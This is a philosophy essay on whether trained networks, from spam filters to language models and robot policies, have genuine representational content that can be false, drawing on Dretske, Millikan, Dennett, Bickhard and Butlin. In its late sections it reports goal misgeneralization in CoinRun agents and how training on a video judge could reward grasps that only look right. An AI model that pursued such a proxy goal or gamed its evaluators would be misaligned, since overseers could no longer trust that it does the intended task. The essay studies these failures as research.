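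But a small procedure may also leave most of a network's states unchanged. If pre-training built the state for Canberra and fine-tuning never affected it, fine-tuning didn't select it, any more than training selected the leftover weight of 0.7 in the spam filter. The argument needs evidence that fine-tuning either strengthened the state or kept it from changing. Without it, we can say that fine-tuning gave the model's answers a function, but not that it gave one to every state that helps produce them.

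Grindrod's own account of a model's outputs doesn't depend on fine-tuning. He proposes to judge them by theories of linguistic meaning instead of theories of mental content. A speaker's words depend on an existing language, and Grindrod thinks a model's words can be meaningful because they belong to that language. For instance, on Millikan's theory, people keep copying the word "blood" because it has helped speakers and hearers deal with blood, and a model that produces the word adds another copy. The sentence "the blood in your veins is blue" would then be false about blood even if a model produced it without any fine-tuning.

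This explains falsehood in outputs without relying on the judges or, unlike Wheeler's argument about chatbots, on the designers' purposes. But it leaves open what K represents, because K, like M, has no public meaning.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant gives a different answer for the model as a whole. He treats it as philosophers of science treat a scientific model, and argues that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production, constructed by its makers, and doesn't represent the world directly. On this view, the answer about blue blood could be an accurate instance of what the makers' judges find appropriate. This fits the rewards in fine-tuning well. But K might still represent something else, since a weather model can represent a storm without each number inside it representing a storm.

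### Prediction without judges

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that text prediction alone can sometimes give states functions that involve the world. A network could predict text by memorising the sequences in its training data, or by tracking the hidden facts that explain why people wrote them. There are far more descriptions than situations. A thousand reports of one football match may use different words, but a network that tracks who won can predict something about all of them. Tracking the result takes less capacity than memorising the reports, so training should favour it.

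They support this with Delétang and colleagues' mathematical result that minimising the loss for next-word prediction is equivalent to finding the most efficient way to compress the text. A compressed description leaves out whatever the reader can work out from the rest. If many reports depend on one result, it is efficient to store that result once. As evidence, they cite networks that learn from written records of board games and develop states that track the board.

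The efficiency argument gives a good reason to expect states to carry information about the world. It gives less support to the claim that carrying this information is their function, because a writer's beliefs explain what they write more directly than the facts do. Many people wrongly think that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the sun, which actually happens in early January, during the northern winter. A network that predicts what these people write does best if it tracks their belief, and a state that tracked the Earth's actual distance from the sun would make its predictions worse. Where writers are nearly always right, as about who won a match, tracking the fact lowers the loss about as much as tracking the belief, so prediction gives no reason to choose the fact over the belief.

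Fiction creates a further difficulty. A network trained on text about Sherlock Holmes predicts that text better if it tracks where he lives, just as it predicts news better if it tracks where a living politician lives. The loss does not distinguish facts about the world from facts about the story. Game records avoid this problem because the moves so far completely determine the position, whatever the players believe. Games are therefore the easiest case for the argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect pre-training to produce states with world-involving content only in limited domains.

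The June 2025 version also applies the idea to in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Patel and Pavlick gave models examples that paired colour words with points in a colour space, such as "cyan" with [0, 100, 100]. Von Oswald and colleagues found that some networks trained to predict sequences carry out something like gradient descent within a single pass through their layers. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may therefore form a temporary objective from the examples, and that pursuing this objective selects activations that serve a task about colours and not merely about words.

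This is the most speculative part of the paper. Even if selection takes place in those few moments, it favours the activations that best fit the examples. If a user swaps the points for cyan and magenta by mistake, those activations will also have them swapped, matching what the user typed but not how the colours look. Also, nothing checks the model's final answer before the activations disappear. In their 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière repeat the argument from pre-training, which they consider most plausible in formally constrained domains, but they don't mention in-context learning.

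### Maps made from text

On a structural theory, the relations among a system's states have to mirror the relations among the things they represent. A map, for example, represents a country partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. Vectors may represent things in the world in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein apply structural theories to language models, alongside theories based on information.

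Suppose a researcher finds that a model's vectors for Lisbon, Madrid, Paris and Warsaw lie along a line in that order, which is also their order from west to east. The same line can also be matched to four people ordered by height or four songs ordered by length, because any ordered set of four matches any other. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) therefore argues that a correspondence with things in the world isn't enough to give a model content about them. The system must exploit the correspondence, and the correspondence must explain how the system succeeds at its task. If the model used the line to answer questions about which city is further east, and got them right because of the order, the songs would be ruled out as what the line represents, because they have nothing to do with the model's success.

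According to the paper, the main obstacle is that such models are limited to text. Success in training is success at producing text, so correspondence with patterns in the text might explain it as well as correspondence with the world would. For example, Rome is slightly further north than New York but has milder winters. Suppose that most writers therefore describe Rome as the more southerly city. A model trained on their work may put Rome south of New York on its internal map. This would be an error if the map represents the Earth, but not if it represents how people write about the Earth.

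*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* considers it a live empirical possibility that models trained only on text represent things in the world. In the example of the cities, helpful evidence would include how the model used its map and what its training rewarded. If the model used the map to answer geographical questions, and training had rewarded answers that matched an atlas, the map's correspondence with the Earth would explain the model's successes better than its correspondence with what people write. If training had rewarded only predicting the next word, the correspondence with what people write would be the better explanation for Rome and New York, and the two would explain success equally well for most other pairs of cities.

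So even when a state has structure, we still have to ask what counted as success in training. Structure does make some contents more plausible than others, because a handful of phrases can't easily explain a map with hundreds of cities in the right places. But the whole map could still represent what people believe about where the cities are.

### Pixels, cups and robot arms

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a model which receives pictures must be closer to the world than one which receives only words. They discuss CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. Training makes the vectors of an image and its own caption more alike, and the vectors of mismatched pairs less alike. CLIP succeeds if it matches each image with its caption. Suppose a photograph of a very lifelike china dog has the caption "dog". A state that responds to dog-like patterns of pixels helps CLIP match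 the two, while a state that represented only real dogs would hinder it. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's states refer to anything beyond such patterns.

If the content of a language model's states depends on what training selected, connecting the model to a robot arm doesn't necessarily change that content. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps, and separate software carries them out. The developers didn't train the language model any further on whether the robot succeeded, so if the arm drops a cup, the model's states stay as they were.

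Vision-language-action models differ in that developers train a single network on images, instructions and movements. Examples are RT-2, OpenVLA and, more recently, Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, at least some internal states in these models persist because they help choose actions that bring about a certain result in the world.

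Suppose a robot learns by trial and error to pick up cups, and its training program rewards it only when a sensor in the gripper registers the weight of a cup. A state C becomes strong when there seems to be a cup ahead, and sets off a grasp. The robot then faces a poster of a cup, C becomes strong, and the gripper closes on air. In training, grasping earned a reward only when there was something to lift, so by the consumer theory C represents a cup within reach, and here it is false. It would be accurate if it represented cup-like pixels. Of these networks, this one is the most like the frog, because the success of its action depended on an object outside it.

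Not all robot training works this way. Developers often train a network to copy the recorded movements of a person who operated the robot by remote control. The loss then measures the difference between the network's movement and the operator's, whether or not either of them lifted anything. If the developers keep only recordings in which the operator picked up the cup, physical success affects which examples the network receives, but not how the program scores its attempts. A network that copies a twitch of the operator's wrist would do better in training than one that leaves it out, although the twitch doesn't help lift the cup.

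Training also needs a person or device to register success. If a person decides from a video whether the robot is holding the cup, they might be fooled by a gripper that merely hovers between the camera and the cup. C could then be rewarded for producing grasps that only look right, and the problem about the judges and blue blood would return. A weight sensor is less prone to this error, though a full jug might trigger it as well as a cup would.

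### Contents for which people have no word

The candidates for content so far, such as ponds, true answers and cups, are all things that people already have words for. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a network's contents are partly or wholly "alien", since its training history and its standards of success are unlike any animal's. Even a network trained on human text may not use human categories, because it may divide up its subject matter in whatever way best serves prediction, reward or control.

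The frog is a mild example. People made up the phrases *frog food* and *small, dark, moving thing* to describe its state, and the frog has neither. Describing what a network's state represents might take a longer phrase. Suppose a pattern in the spam filter is strong when a message sets a deadline of less than two days and comes from a sender the user has never answered. No English word covers just these messages, but the description is clear enough. If something made the pattern strong for an old friend's note, the pattern would misrepresent that note.

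A researcher who finds this pattern might label it "urgency". Suppose a hospital that the user has often written to moves an appointment to the following morning. The message is urgent but the pattern stays weak, so the researcher records an error. The error is in the label, because the user had answered this sender before and the pattern was correct. The wrong label can also hide a real misrepresentation. If a fault makes the pattern strong for an urgent message from the user's sister, whose letters the user always answers, the researcher records a success even though the pattern is false. The evidence that a state misrepresents can therefore be no stronger than the evidence for what it represents.

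Some contents might be impossible to describe in any text short enough for a person to read. Errors would then be hard to find but still possible. If training had kept a state because it tracked some very complicated condition, the state would be wrong when the condition didn't hold, even if no one could say what the condition was.

Theories of content may need changing too. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), observe that philosophers developed these theories with humans in mind. They propose separating what is essential in a theory from what is specific to humans, and applying the more abstract version to machines. On a well-known account of names, for example, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. A network may have no such intention. One can then ask what the intention does for human speakers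 and whether something in the network does the same job, rather than conclude that the network's names refer to nothing.

The abstract theory could leave out too much. If it requires only that a state respond to something and that feedback hold it in place, the marble in the bowl comes close to having content. In their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mostly apply theories that philosophers developed for animals, but in their blog post they accept that the best theory for networks may be substantially different. Such a theory would still have to distinguish content from mere correlation and explain how error is possible. It should also identify which internal states have content and help predict what happens when someone alters them.

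Identifying the right states may become harder as developers connect models to other software. Suppose a chatbot searches the web, saves a note that a museum opens at nine, and consults the note a week later, after the museum has changed its hours. The note is out of date, and the pattern of activations that forms when the model reads it may be too. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the model, to a planning module or to the whole loop of searching, saving and reading. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. The activations might represent only what is written in the note, which would make them accurate even though the note misrepresents the museum's hours.

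## Is a function acquired in training still borrowed from people?

If fine-tuning kept K because it raised the probability of approved answers, somebody had to do the approving. People also chose the loss and collected the text. So if K is wrong when it is strong for "blue", the standard seems to have come from them, as the fuel gauge's standard came from its makers. For M, the spam filter's pattern for requests for money, the argument runs as follows:

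1. M has its training function because it helped the filter succeed in training.
2. The engineers decided what counted as success when they chose the loss and the labelled messages.
3. So M has its function because of what the engineers decided.
4. Content that depends on other people's thoughts is derived, so any content M gets from this function is derived.

The first three steps are hard to fault, although the engineers had less control over M than these steps imply. If the engineers had reversed the targets, with 0 for spam and 1 for everything else, training would have made M lower the output instead of raising it. But M would have been useful for the same reason, which is that requests for money are more common in spam.

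The word "depends" in step 4 can mean two things. A stop sign's meaning depends on what people have agreed it means. A child's thoughts about tides may depend on her parents' decision to live by the sea, but only because that decision led her to think about tides. Her parents don't determine what she thinks. The argument works only if M is like the stop sign in this respect.

### Contact with the world at second hand

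Cojocariu thinks that language models borrow their contact with the world from people. He accepts Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that fine-tuning is real selection, but asks what it selects for. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the animal that has the state also suffers when the state is wrong. In fine-tuning, by contrast, a judge compares an answer with beliefs she formed through her own dealings with the world, and the model receives only a number.

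Cojocariu supports this with a story about settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. Gravity there is 0.38 of Earth's and there is no breathable air outdoors, so words such as "heavy" and "outside" soon take on new meanings for the settlers. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written. He concludes that the model's states track text about a world rather than the world itself.

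But a frog would do no better in a laboratory where every small, dark, moving thing was a pellet. It would keep snapping, and few people would conclude that its brain state had never been about prey. On teleosemantic theories, the state can be false there because its content stays the same when the surroundings change. Cojocariu stresses that the frog's state, unlike the model's, stops when the fly goes away. But people can think about absent things, so a state can have content without stopping when its object goes away.

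He also compares the model's states to pictures. A photograph of a cat owes its structure to a real cat, but he says that no one would take it to refer to the cat. Many people would take it that way, and Dretske, in *Experience as Representation*, counts pictures among the familiar representations, along with thermometers and speedometers. He calls them conventional because their power to represent rests on people's purposes and intentions.

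The judges' role is a more serious matter, but a pupil can learn from a teacher's ticks and crosses that Canberra is the capital of Australia, never go there, and still have a belief of her own. Cojocariu could answer that the pupil can connect the word "capital" to towns and people she knows at first hand, whereas a model has no such first-hand knowledge. This may be a good reason to doubt that the model's states have any content about the world, but it is not a reason to think that they have such content and borrow it from the judges.

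### Who arranged the lesson?

Dretske's account of conditioning offers a reply to the borrowed-standard argument. On this account, a state gets its function by coming to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates it with a bird that tries some red pellets, finds them palatable and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in the state that goes with red pellets. On Dretske's view, the state now represents red pellets. The account doesn't require a teacher. If a psychologist put the pellets in the cage, her choice explains why the bird learned about red pellets and not green ones. But if the same pellets had spilled from a lorry, the bird would have learned in the same way, and its state would still represent red pellets.

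We can try this with the filter by keeping the events of its training and removing the intentions. Suppose its labels come from people who press a "junk" button only to tidy their inboxes, and a forgotten program trains the filter on the results. Every weight changes as it would have under the engineers' supervision, and M forms because requests for money predict the label. M still has its training function. But if the fuel gauge's parts had fallen together by accident in a scrapyard, its needle wouldn't be supposed to show anything.

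Butlin argues that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also learned in the way Dretske describes. Some pattern of activations comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training preserves the weights through which this pattern produces the answer "panda". The bird could presumably see red before its lesson, whereas the same training process both created AlexNet's panda pattern and connected it to the answer. Dretske's account allows this, provided the correlation helps explain why the connection lasted.

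Dretske's view of machines is harder to establish. Butlin notes that *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in connectionist systems, an older name for neural networks. But in a 1993 paper Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because intelligence must be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. In correspondence with Dennett, he allowed that people could in principle create an artefact that *acquired* original content, but not one that had it from the moment it was created. These remarks are consistent if "artificial" describes what a manufacturer puts into a machine and not what the machine later learns. On that reading, the 1993 argument rules out original content in states that engineers install, but not in states the machine acquires through training.

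Dretske's later work doesn't suggest any objection to manufacture as such. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, Dretske (2000) defends the title's claim, with many qualifications. Being able to make a mind would be a hopeless test of understanding minds if nothing people made could have one. He adds that making something isn't enough to understand it. His son once assembled a television from a kit by following the manual, without learning how television worked. Engineers who run a training program are in much the same position, except that the television's designer knew what its parts were for, and nobody knew this about M.

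The borrowed-standard argument can still be applied to what makes training work. A pellet rewards the bird because the bird needs food and likes the taste, whereas a fall in the loss changes the filter only because engineers wrote a program that responds to it. The bird already had an appetite before training, but engineers had to supply the filter's equivalent. One answer is that the bird didn't choose its appetite either.

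### The sleeper's robot

Dennett tests this answer with a story. Someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century plans to sleep in a capsule until 2401. A fixed shelter couldn't be moved if someone decided to build a road through the site, so the sleeper designs a robot to carry the capsule, find energy, avoid danger and deal with other people's robots. Because its owner is asleep, the robot has to make its own plans, and some of them may take a century or go against the owner's interests.

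If artefacts have only derived content, then so do the robot's plans, however clever they are. But Dennett, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, holds that natural selection designed us as survival machines to preserve our genes, much as the robot was designed to preserve the sleeper. Human content would then be derived too, and no content would be "original". A trained network might well borrow its standard from people, but this wouldn't set it apart from us.

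In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), Adams and Aizawa reply to four claims they find in Dennett's discussion: that humans lack original content, that they have only derived content, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original content doesn't exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. (The second and third claims fit together badly, since humans can hardly have only derived content if nothing distinguishes it from original content.) In a note, they accept that people may have innate representations but deny that these are representations for the genes, because genes don't use them.

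This observation about genes points to a weakness in Dennett's analogy. The gauge gets its content from people who have thoughts about petrol. Genes have no thoughts, so our thoughts can't get their content from theirs. Dennett recognises the problem and answers that natural selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another without representing the reason. That may be enough to give us functions. But a stop sign's meaning is derived because it depends on someone else's thoughts, and that is a much stronger condition than having a function with a history.

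Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, points out that if a system's content is derived, something outside the system must at least partly explain it, but an outside explanation doesn't guarantee that the content is derived. He also doubts that natural selection explains as much as Dennett needs, drawing on Elliott Sober's argument that selection only eliminates. If an animal inherits a useful trait from her mother, mutation and inheritance explain why she has it, and the death of an uncle who lacked it is irrelevant. Other philosophers, including Neander, disagree about cases where selection is cumulative.

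Sober's argument doesn't support the filter. Gradient descent altered this particular network, so the outside explanation of M is more direct than any evolutionary explanation of a person's thoughts. If an outside explanation were enough to make content borrowed, M's content would be borrowed even if ours weren't.

It isn't enough, because what causes a content need not be part of what makes it that content. According to Dretske, people change or even remove a conventional representation's meaning when they change how they use or regard it, which suggests a way to tell the difference. A government could decide that stop signs will mean "give way". But if everyone at the email company decided that M was about coin collecting, this wouldn't alter what lowered the loss last year, and so it wouldn't alter M's training function. Their decision could alter M's deployment function, as happened to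 S when the accountant began collecting invoices. By this test, deployment functions give conventional content, while any content that comes from training functions is natural.

The result holds only if the events of training are enough to determine what K represents. If K represents *this is true* rather than *the judges will think this true* only because of what the judges intended, its content is still borrowed from them.

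### Does having a goal make the function the system's own?

AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the training program supplies the correct output for every input. In reinforcement learning, the program supplies only a reward, and each output affects the next input. Butlin's main example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, with the change in score as its reward.

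DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, γ is a number that discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose picking up a key scores nothing but allows the player to open a door, which scores 10 and ends the game. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and each adjustment corrects half the error. After one game, the estimate for opening the door is 5 and the estimate for picking up the key is still 0. In the second game, the error for the key is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. Over many games, the estimates approach 10 for the door and 9 for the key. The system comes to pick up the key because this lets it open the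 door later.

Butlin argues that only systems whose training is sensitive to such later benefits have goals and so count as agents. AlexNet isn't an agent on this view, because its answers have no effect on which picture comes next. But he holds that both kinds of training give functions to features of the system. A heart also has a function without being an agent.

Butlin's result about agency therefore doesn't settle whether a function belongs to the system or to people, and he says that his paper isn't concerned with representation. People chose the game score as DQN's reward just as they chose AlexNet's labels. They specified less for DQN, because each of AlexNet's training pictures came with its correct label, while nobody had decided that picking up the key was right. But this difference doesn't extend to internal states, because nobody told AlexNet to look for black and white fur either.

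Agency may still matter to whether an *error* belongs to the system. If a false state makes DQN miss the key, it sets back a goal DQN is pursuing. It doesn't seem to matter that programmers gave DQN this goal, since people don't choose their need for food either. A second network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves might make the same mistake, but Butlin denies that the copy would be an agent. The usefulness of the moves shaped the copy's training data but played no part in how the copy itself learned. He takes the same view of language models that have only been pre-trained, because their predictions during training don't affect the text they receive next. Reinforcement learning over whole conversations could make a model an agent if the training rewarded early remarks for what they made possible later.

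### Errors that the system can detect

Bickhard argues in *Interaction and Representation* that, beyond having a goal, a system must be able to detect that a state is in error for that state to represent something *for* the system. Theories based on history fail this test, he says, because a frog can't compare its present state with the evolution of fly detection. An outside observer could make the comparison and conclude that the frog was wrong, but then the error would exist only for the observer.

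On Bickhard's alternative, the state of the frog's visual system sets up an indication that the frog can now flick its tongue and eat, and that doing so will lead to a certain internal state. The frog represents this opportunity to eat rather than the fly. If it flicks its tongue and the internal state doesn't follow, the indication was false, and the failure can affect what the frog does next.

Bickhard's argument against history seems to conflate what makes a state false with what reveals that it is false. A driver who runs out of petrol can discover that the gauge was wrong without knowing what its designer intended. Similarly, history could determine what the frog's state is supposed to indicate, while a missing meal revealed the error. A defender of training functions could then accept his requirement as an account of when an error is an error for the system.

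Bickhard also gives an account of function that doesn't depend on history. A process serves a function when it helps the system it belongs to continue to exist. A flame's heat, for example, keeps the flame above the temperature it needs to burn and helps draw in fresh oxygen. The heart of a lion that popped into existence this minute would therefore serve a function. Philosophers call accounts of this kind organisational theories.

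Suppose the email company checks the spam filter every month and switches it off if it sorts fewer than 95% of messages correctly. If M is often false, the filter makes mistakes and the company switches it off. M's accuracy therefore helps keep the filter running, which looks like the contribution these theories require.

A dairy cow shows why this conclusion may be premature. If the farmer slaughters cows that give little milk, a cow's milk yield helps keep her alive, but only because of what the farmer wants. Her heart keeps her alive whatever he wants. What the filter does helps keep it in use only because of what people want, as with the milk yield, and it has no part that sustains it regardless, as the heart sustains the cow. Bickhard contrasts the flame with a chemical bath that lasts only while something outside it maintains the flow of chemicals, and the filter's electricity also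 comes from outside.

It is also unclear what would cease to exist. The filter does nothing to maintain its stored weights, and the company could leave them unused for ten years and then run them again. A single run of the filter ends once it has sorted a message, correctly or not. The email service comes closer to sustaining itself, since satisfied customers pay for the electricity. M might have an organisational function as part of that larger system, but the system includes the people who run the service.

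The filter does worse at detecting its own errors. When it blocks the plumber's genuine invoice, nothing in it registers the mistake, and the company finds out only when someone complains. During training, the program compared each output with a label, but this stopped when the company deployed the filter. Bickhard concludes that networks trained to sort inputs don't represent anything for themselves, although they could help to set up representations in a larger system. He doesn't rule out that machines of some other kind could represent.

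The robot that grasps cups could pass the test of detection. When it reaches for the poster of a cup, it could be set to expect a signal from its weight sensor and to try something else if none comes. Similarly, a program that writes software could run its code and revise it when a test fails. Both systems would respond to their own failures, although their continued existence may not be at stake. An organisational theorist would still deny that the error matters to the robot. A system can therefore meet the demand about detection without meeting the one about survival, and existing engineering methods can meet the first much more easily.

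Misrepresentation in general doesn't seem to require meeting either demand. The gauge's reading is false when the tank is empty, although the gauge can't detect the error and isn't harmed by it. People also hold false beliefs about distant stars without ever discovering the error or being harmed by it.

### What follows for experience on Dretske's theory

Whether a network's functions are borrowed matters on Dretske's theory of experience. As Skokowski explains in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske holds in his 1995 book that all mental facts are facts about representation, and that representation depends on functions of providing information. On his theory, experiences require natural functions, which nobody assigns. A fuel gauge represents the petrol level but has no experience of it, because people assigned the needle its function.

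On this theory, natural functions are either systemic, meaning they are inherited from evolution and give rise to experiences, or acquired, meaning they come from an individual's learning and give rise to thoughts. A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same experience as an adult standing in the same place, but only the adult believes that it is a tree. Dretske compares learning to putting marks on the blank dial of a speedometer whose needle already varied with the car's speed. Not every systemic representation is an experience. Early stages of vision may register sharp changes in brightness, but these states aren't experiences because the perceiver can't learn to form beliefs from them.

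If the borrowed-standard argument is right, all of a trained network's contents are conventional, and the network has no more experience than the gauge, however well it performs.

The reply from learning seems more likely to be right for states whose content the events of training can fix. If it is right, M's function is natural, but M acquired it by learning. On Dretske's theory, M could then be something like a thought that a message asks for money without being an experience of anything. An animal's learning builds on senses that evolution supplied, while a network's builds on a camera or a stream of text, whose function people decided.

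Pre-training adjusts a single network and passes nothing down a line of descent, so it is more like a long education than like evolution. Treating pre-training as a network's evolution and fine-tuning as its learning therefore doesn't show that the network has inherited functions. The evolutionary search among rival networks is a better candidate. Each new network there starts with weights copied from earlier ones that did well, so its states could have functions before it had learned anything.

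If Dennett is right that human and machine content are derived in the same way, Dretske can't exclude machines on the basis of where their functions come from, since the same reasoning would exclude us. He would have to rely on other differences, such as whether a state can support beliefs. Bickhard's account of function would cause a different problem for Dretske, because it makes history irrelevant to function and so removes the distinction between inherited and learned functions that Dretske uses to separate experience from thought.

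Dretske's reliance on history also makes his view harder to accept. Suppose an evolutionary search and gradient descent produced the same weights. The network from the search might qualify for experience while the other did not, even though both would respond identically to every input. Dretske accepts that biologically identical animals with different histories can have different experiences, but he acknowledges that fewer philosophers will accept this about experience than about belief.

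## What counts as an error when the designers' aim and the training history diverge?

A proxy is a feature that accompanied the intended target in training but need not accompany it later. While the two occur together, a state that is right about one is right about the other, so it makes no practical difference whether the designers' aim or the training history sets the standard for error. When one occurs without the other, the same state can be false by one standard and accurate by the other.

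### Wolves on snow

The best-known example is a classifier for telling wolves from huskies, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining the predictions of classifiers. The researchers produced the fault on purpose by hand-picking 20 training photographs in which every wolf was on snow and no husky was. The classifier received features from an early layer of a network that Google had already trained, so the 20 photographs only determined how much weight each feature got. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

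To test whether people would notice that the classifier was using snow, the researchers showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had influenced the answer, three students trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment measured trust in a small group of people, so it doesn't show how often classifiers pick up such proxies by accident.

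Because the researchers wanted a bad classifier, its answer may be false while the state behind the answer is accurate. Suppose a garage owner builds a fuel gauge that always reads "full", to test whether apprentices notice that the reading is false. The reading must still mean *full tank*, as on any other dial, even though the owner wanted it to be false. Likewise, the answer "wolf" is false of a husky on snow, as the researchers intended. But they also intended the classifier to respond to snow, and there was snow in the picture. If their intention gives the state behind the answer its content, that state was accurate. By the same standard, the state would be false if a pale floor produced it.

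A ranger who used the classifier to count wolves would have a different purpose. If the wolves in the area mostly appeared on snow, the state would help the ranger by carrying information about wolves. Its function in deployment would then be to indicate wolves, so it would be false when applied to the husky.

### Why perfect correlation leaves the content open

The training history doesn't decide between *wolf* and *snow*. Let wolf(x) be 1 if photograph x shows a wolf and 0 if it doesn't, and define snow(x) in the same way. In training,

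wolf(x) = snow(x) for all 20 photographs.

The loss depends only on the classifier's outputs for these photographs and on their labels. Describing the training in terms of snow instead of wolves would therefore leave every output, loss and weight update the same.

We could try to break the tie by asking what would have happened with other photographs. If a few of the huskies had been on snow, the state would have been strong for them because it responds to snow, which favours *snow* as its content. But this would have raised the loss, and training would have reduced the state's influence, which favours *wolf*. The same choice arises for the frog's fly detector, where Neander's theory looks to what the state responds to and the consumer theory looks to what made the response succeed.

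A researcher could show, by editing photographs, that the finished classifier responds to snow and ignores the animal's ears. This would distinguish it from the filter with two weights, which came to rely on both signs that occurred together. But the experiment wouldn't show which of the two theories of content is right.

### X-rays from two hospitals

In the next case, nobody introduced the proxy deliberately. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and an Indiana hospital network. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

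They measured performance by the AUC, which is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Networks that trained at one hospital did worse at the other. The NIH network's AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695, and the Mount Sinai network's from 0.802 to 0.717. A network that trained on images from both had these results:

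| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai, mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 may not reflect a failure to cope with new hospitals, because the network did no better within either of its own hospitals than it did in Indiana. The Indiana estimate is rough, since there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there. Much of the network's success on the mixed images probably came from telling the hospitals apart, which doesn't help when all the patients are from one place. Ranking those images by hospital alone gives 0.861.

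Zech and colleagues tested this by choosing training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of the total. When the pneumonia rate was the same at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on mixed images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on mixed images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Like the retraining test suggested earlier for the spam filter, this comparison gives good evidence that training favoured information about the hospital because that information lowered the loss.

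It doesn't identify a particular state inside the network. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise hospitals, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, so the information was available in the images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

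Suppose the pneumonia network has a state H that is strong for Mount Sinai images and raises their scores. If H represents pneumonia, which the engineers wanted to detect, it is false when a healthy patient has an X-ray there. But about two thirds of the Mount Sinai images in training also showed no pneumonia. A consumer theorist could reply that training kept H because of its successes, as selection kept the frog's state because of the flies it helped catch. But the healthy patients also shaped H's effect. If the hospital is the only information available, the loss is lowest when the score equals the proportion of that hospital's images that show pneumonia, which is 0.342 for Mount Sinai and 0.012 for NIH. Without the healthy patients, training would have pushed the Mount Sinai scores towards 1.

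H's training history therefore fits the content *from a group in which about a third have pneumonia* better than it fits *pneumonia*, and the first content is true of the healthy patient. Training gives H a more definite content than it gave the snow state, because the proxy and the target often occurred without each other during H's training. H can still be false by this standard. If an Indiana hospital used a token like Mount Sinai's and this made H strong, H would misrepresent which group the patient came from.

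### An accurate state put to bad use

If H is right about the hospital but the network gives a healthy patient a high score, the fault lies in how later layers use H. A compass that points north is still accurate when a sailor follows it north to reach a harbour in the south. The distinction matters for repairs because engineers would correct a false state by changing what produces it, but they could leave an accurate state alone and change how later layers use it.

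In one example, from the simple video game CoinRun, perhaps none of the agent's states misrepresented its surroundings. The agent has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it.

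Later work supports this result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to follow the coin anywhere if its position varied over the last fifth of the level during training. But the number of coins an agent collects is a poor guide to its aim, because a coin is often on its path anyway. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a success rate of 59.13% for a standard agent when the coins were moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and suggests that the standard agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

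An agent that runs past the coin may have registered accurately that the way to the right was clear, without mistaking the wall for a coin. If another of its states amounted to the instruction *go right*, that instruction was a bad one in these levels, but it wasn't false, because instructions can't be false.

The agents had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates are a better candidate for a false state. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates for 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. The designers meant the critic to estimate reward, and training corrected its estimates towards the rewards that followed, so a high estimate at a bare wall is false by both standards. The critic may still have derived that estimate from a state that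 accurately registered the wall.

The actor didn't keep the agent where the critic's value estimate was highest, which was typically just before the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. We can't assume that a state means the same thing in one part of a system as in another.

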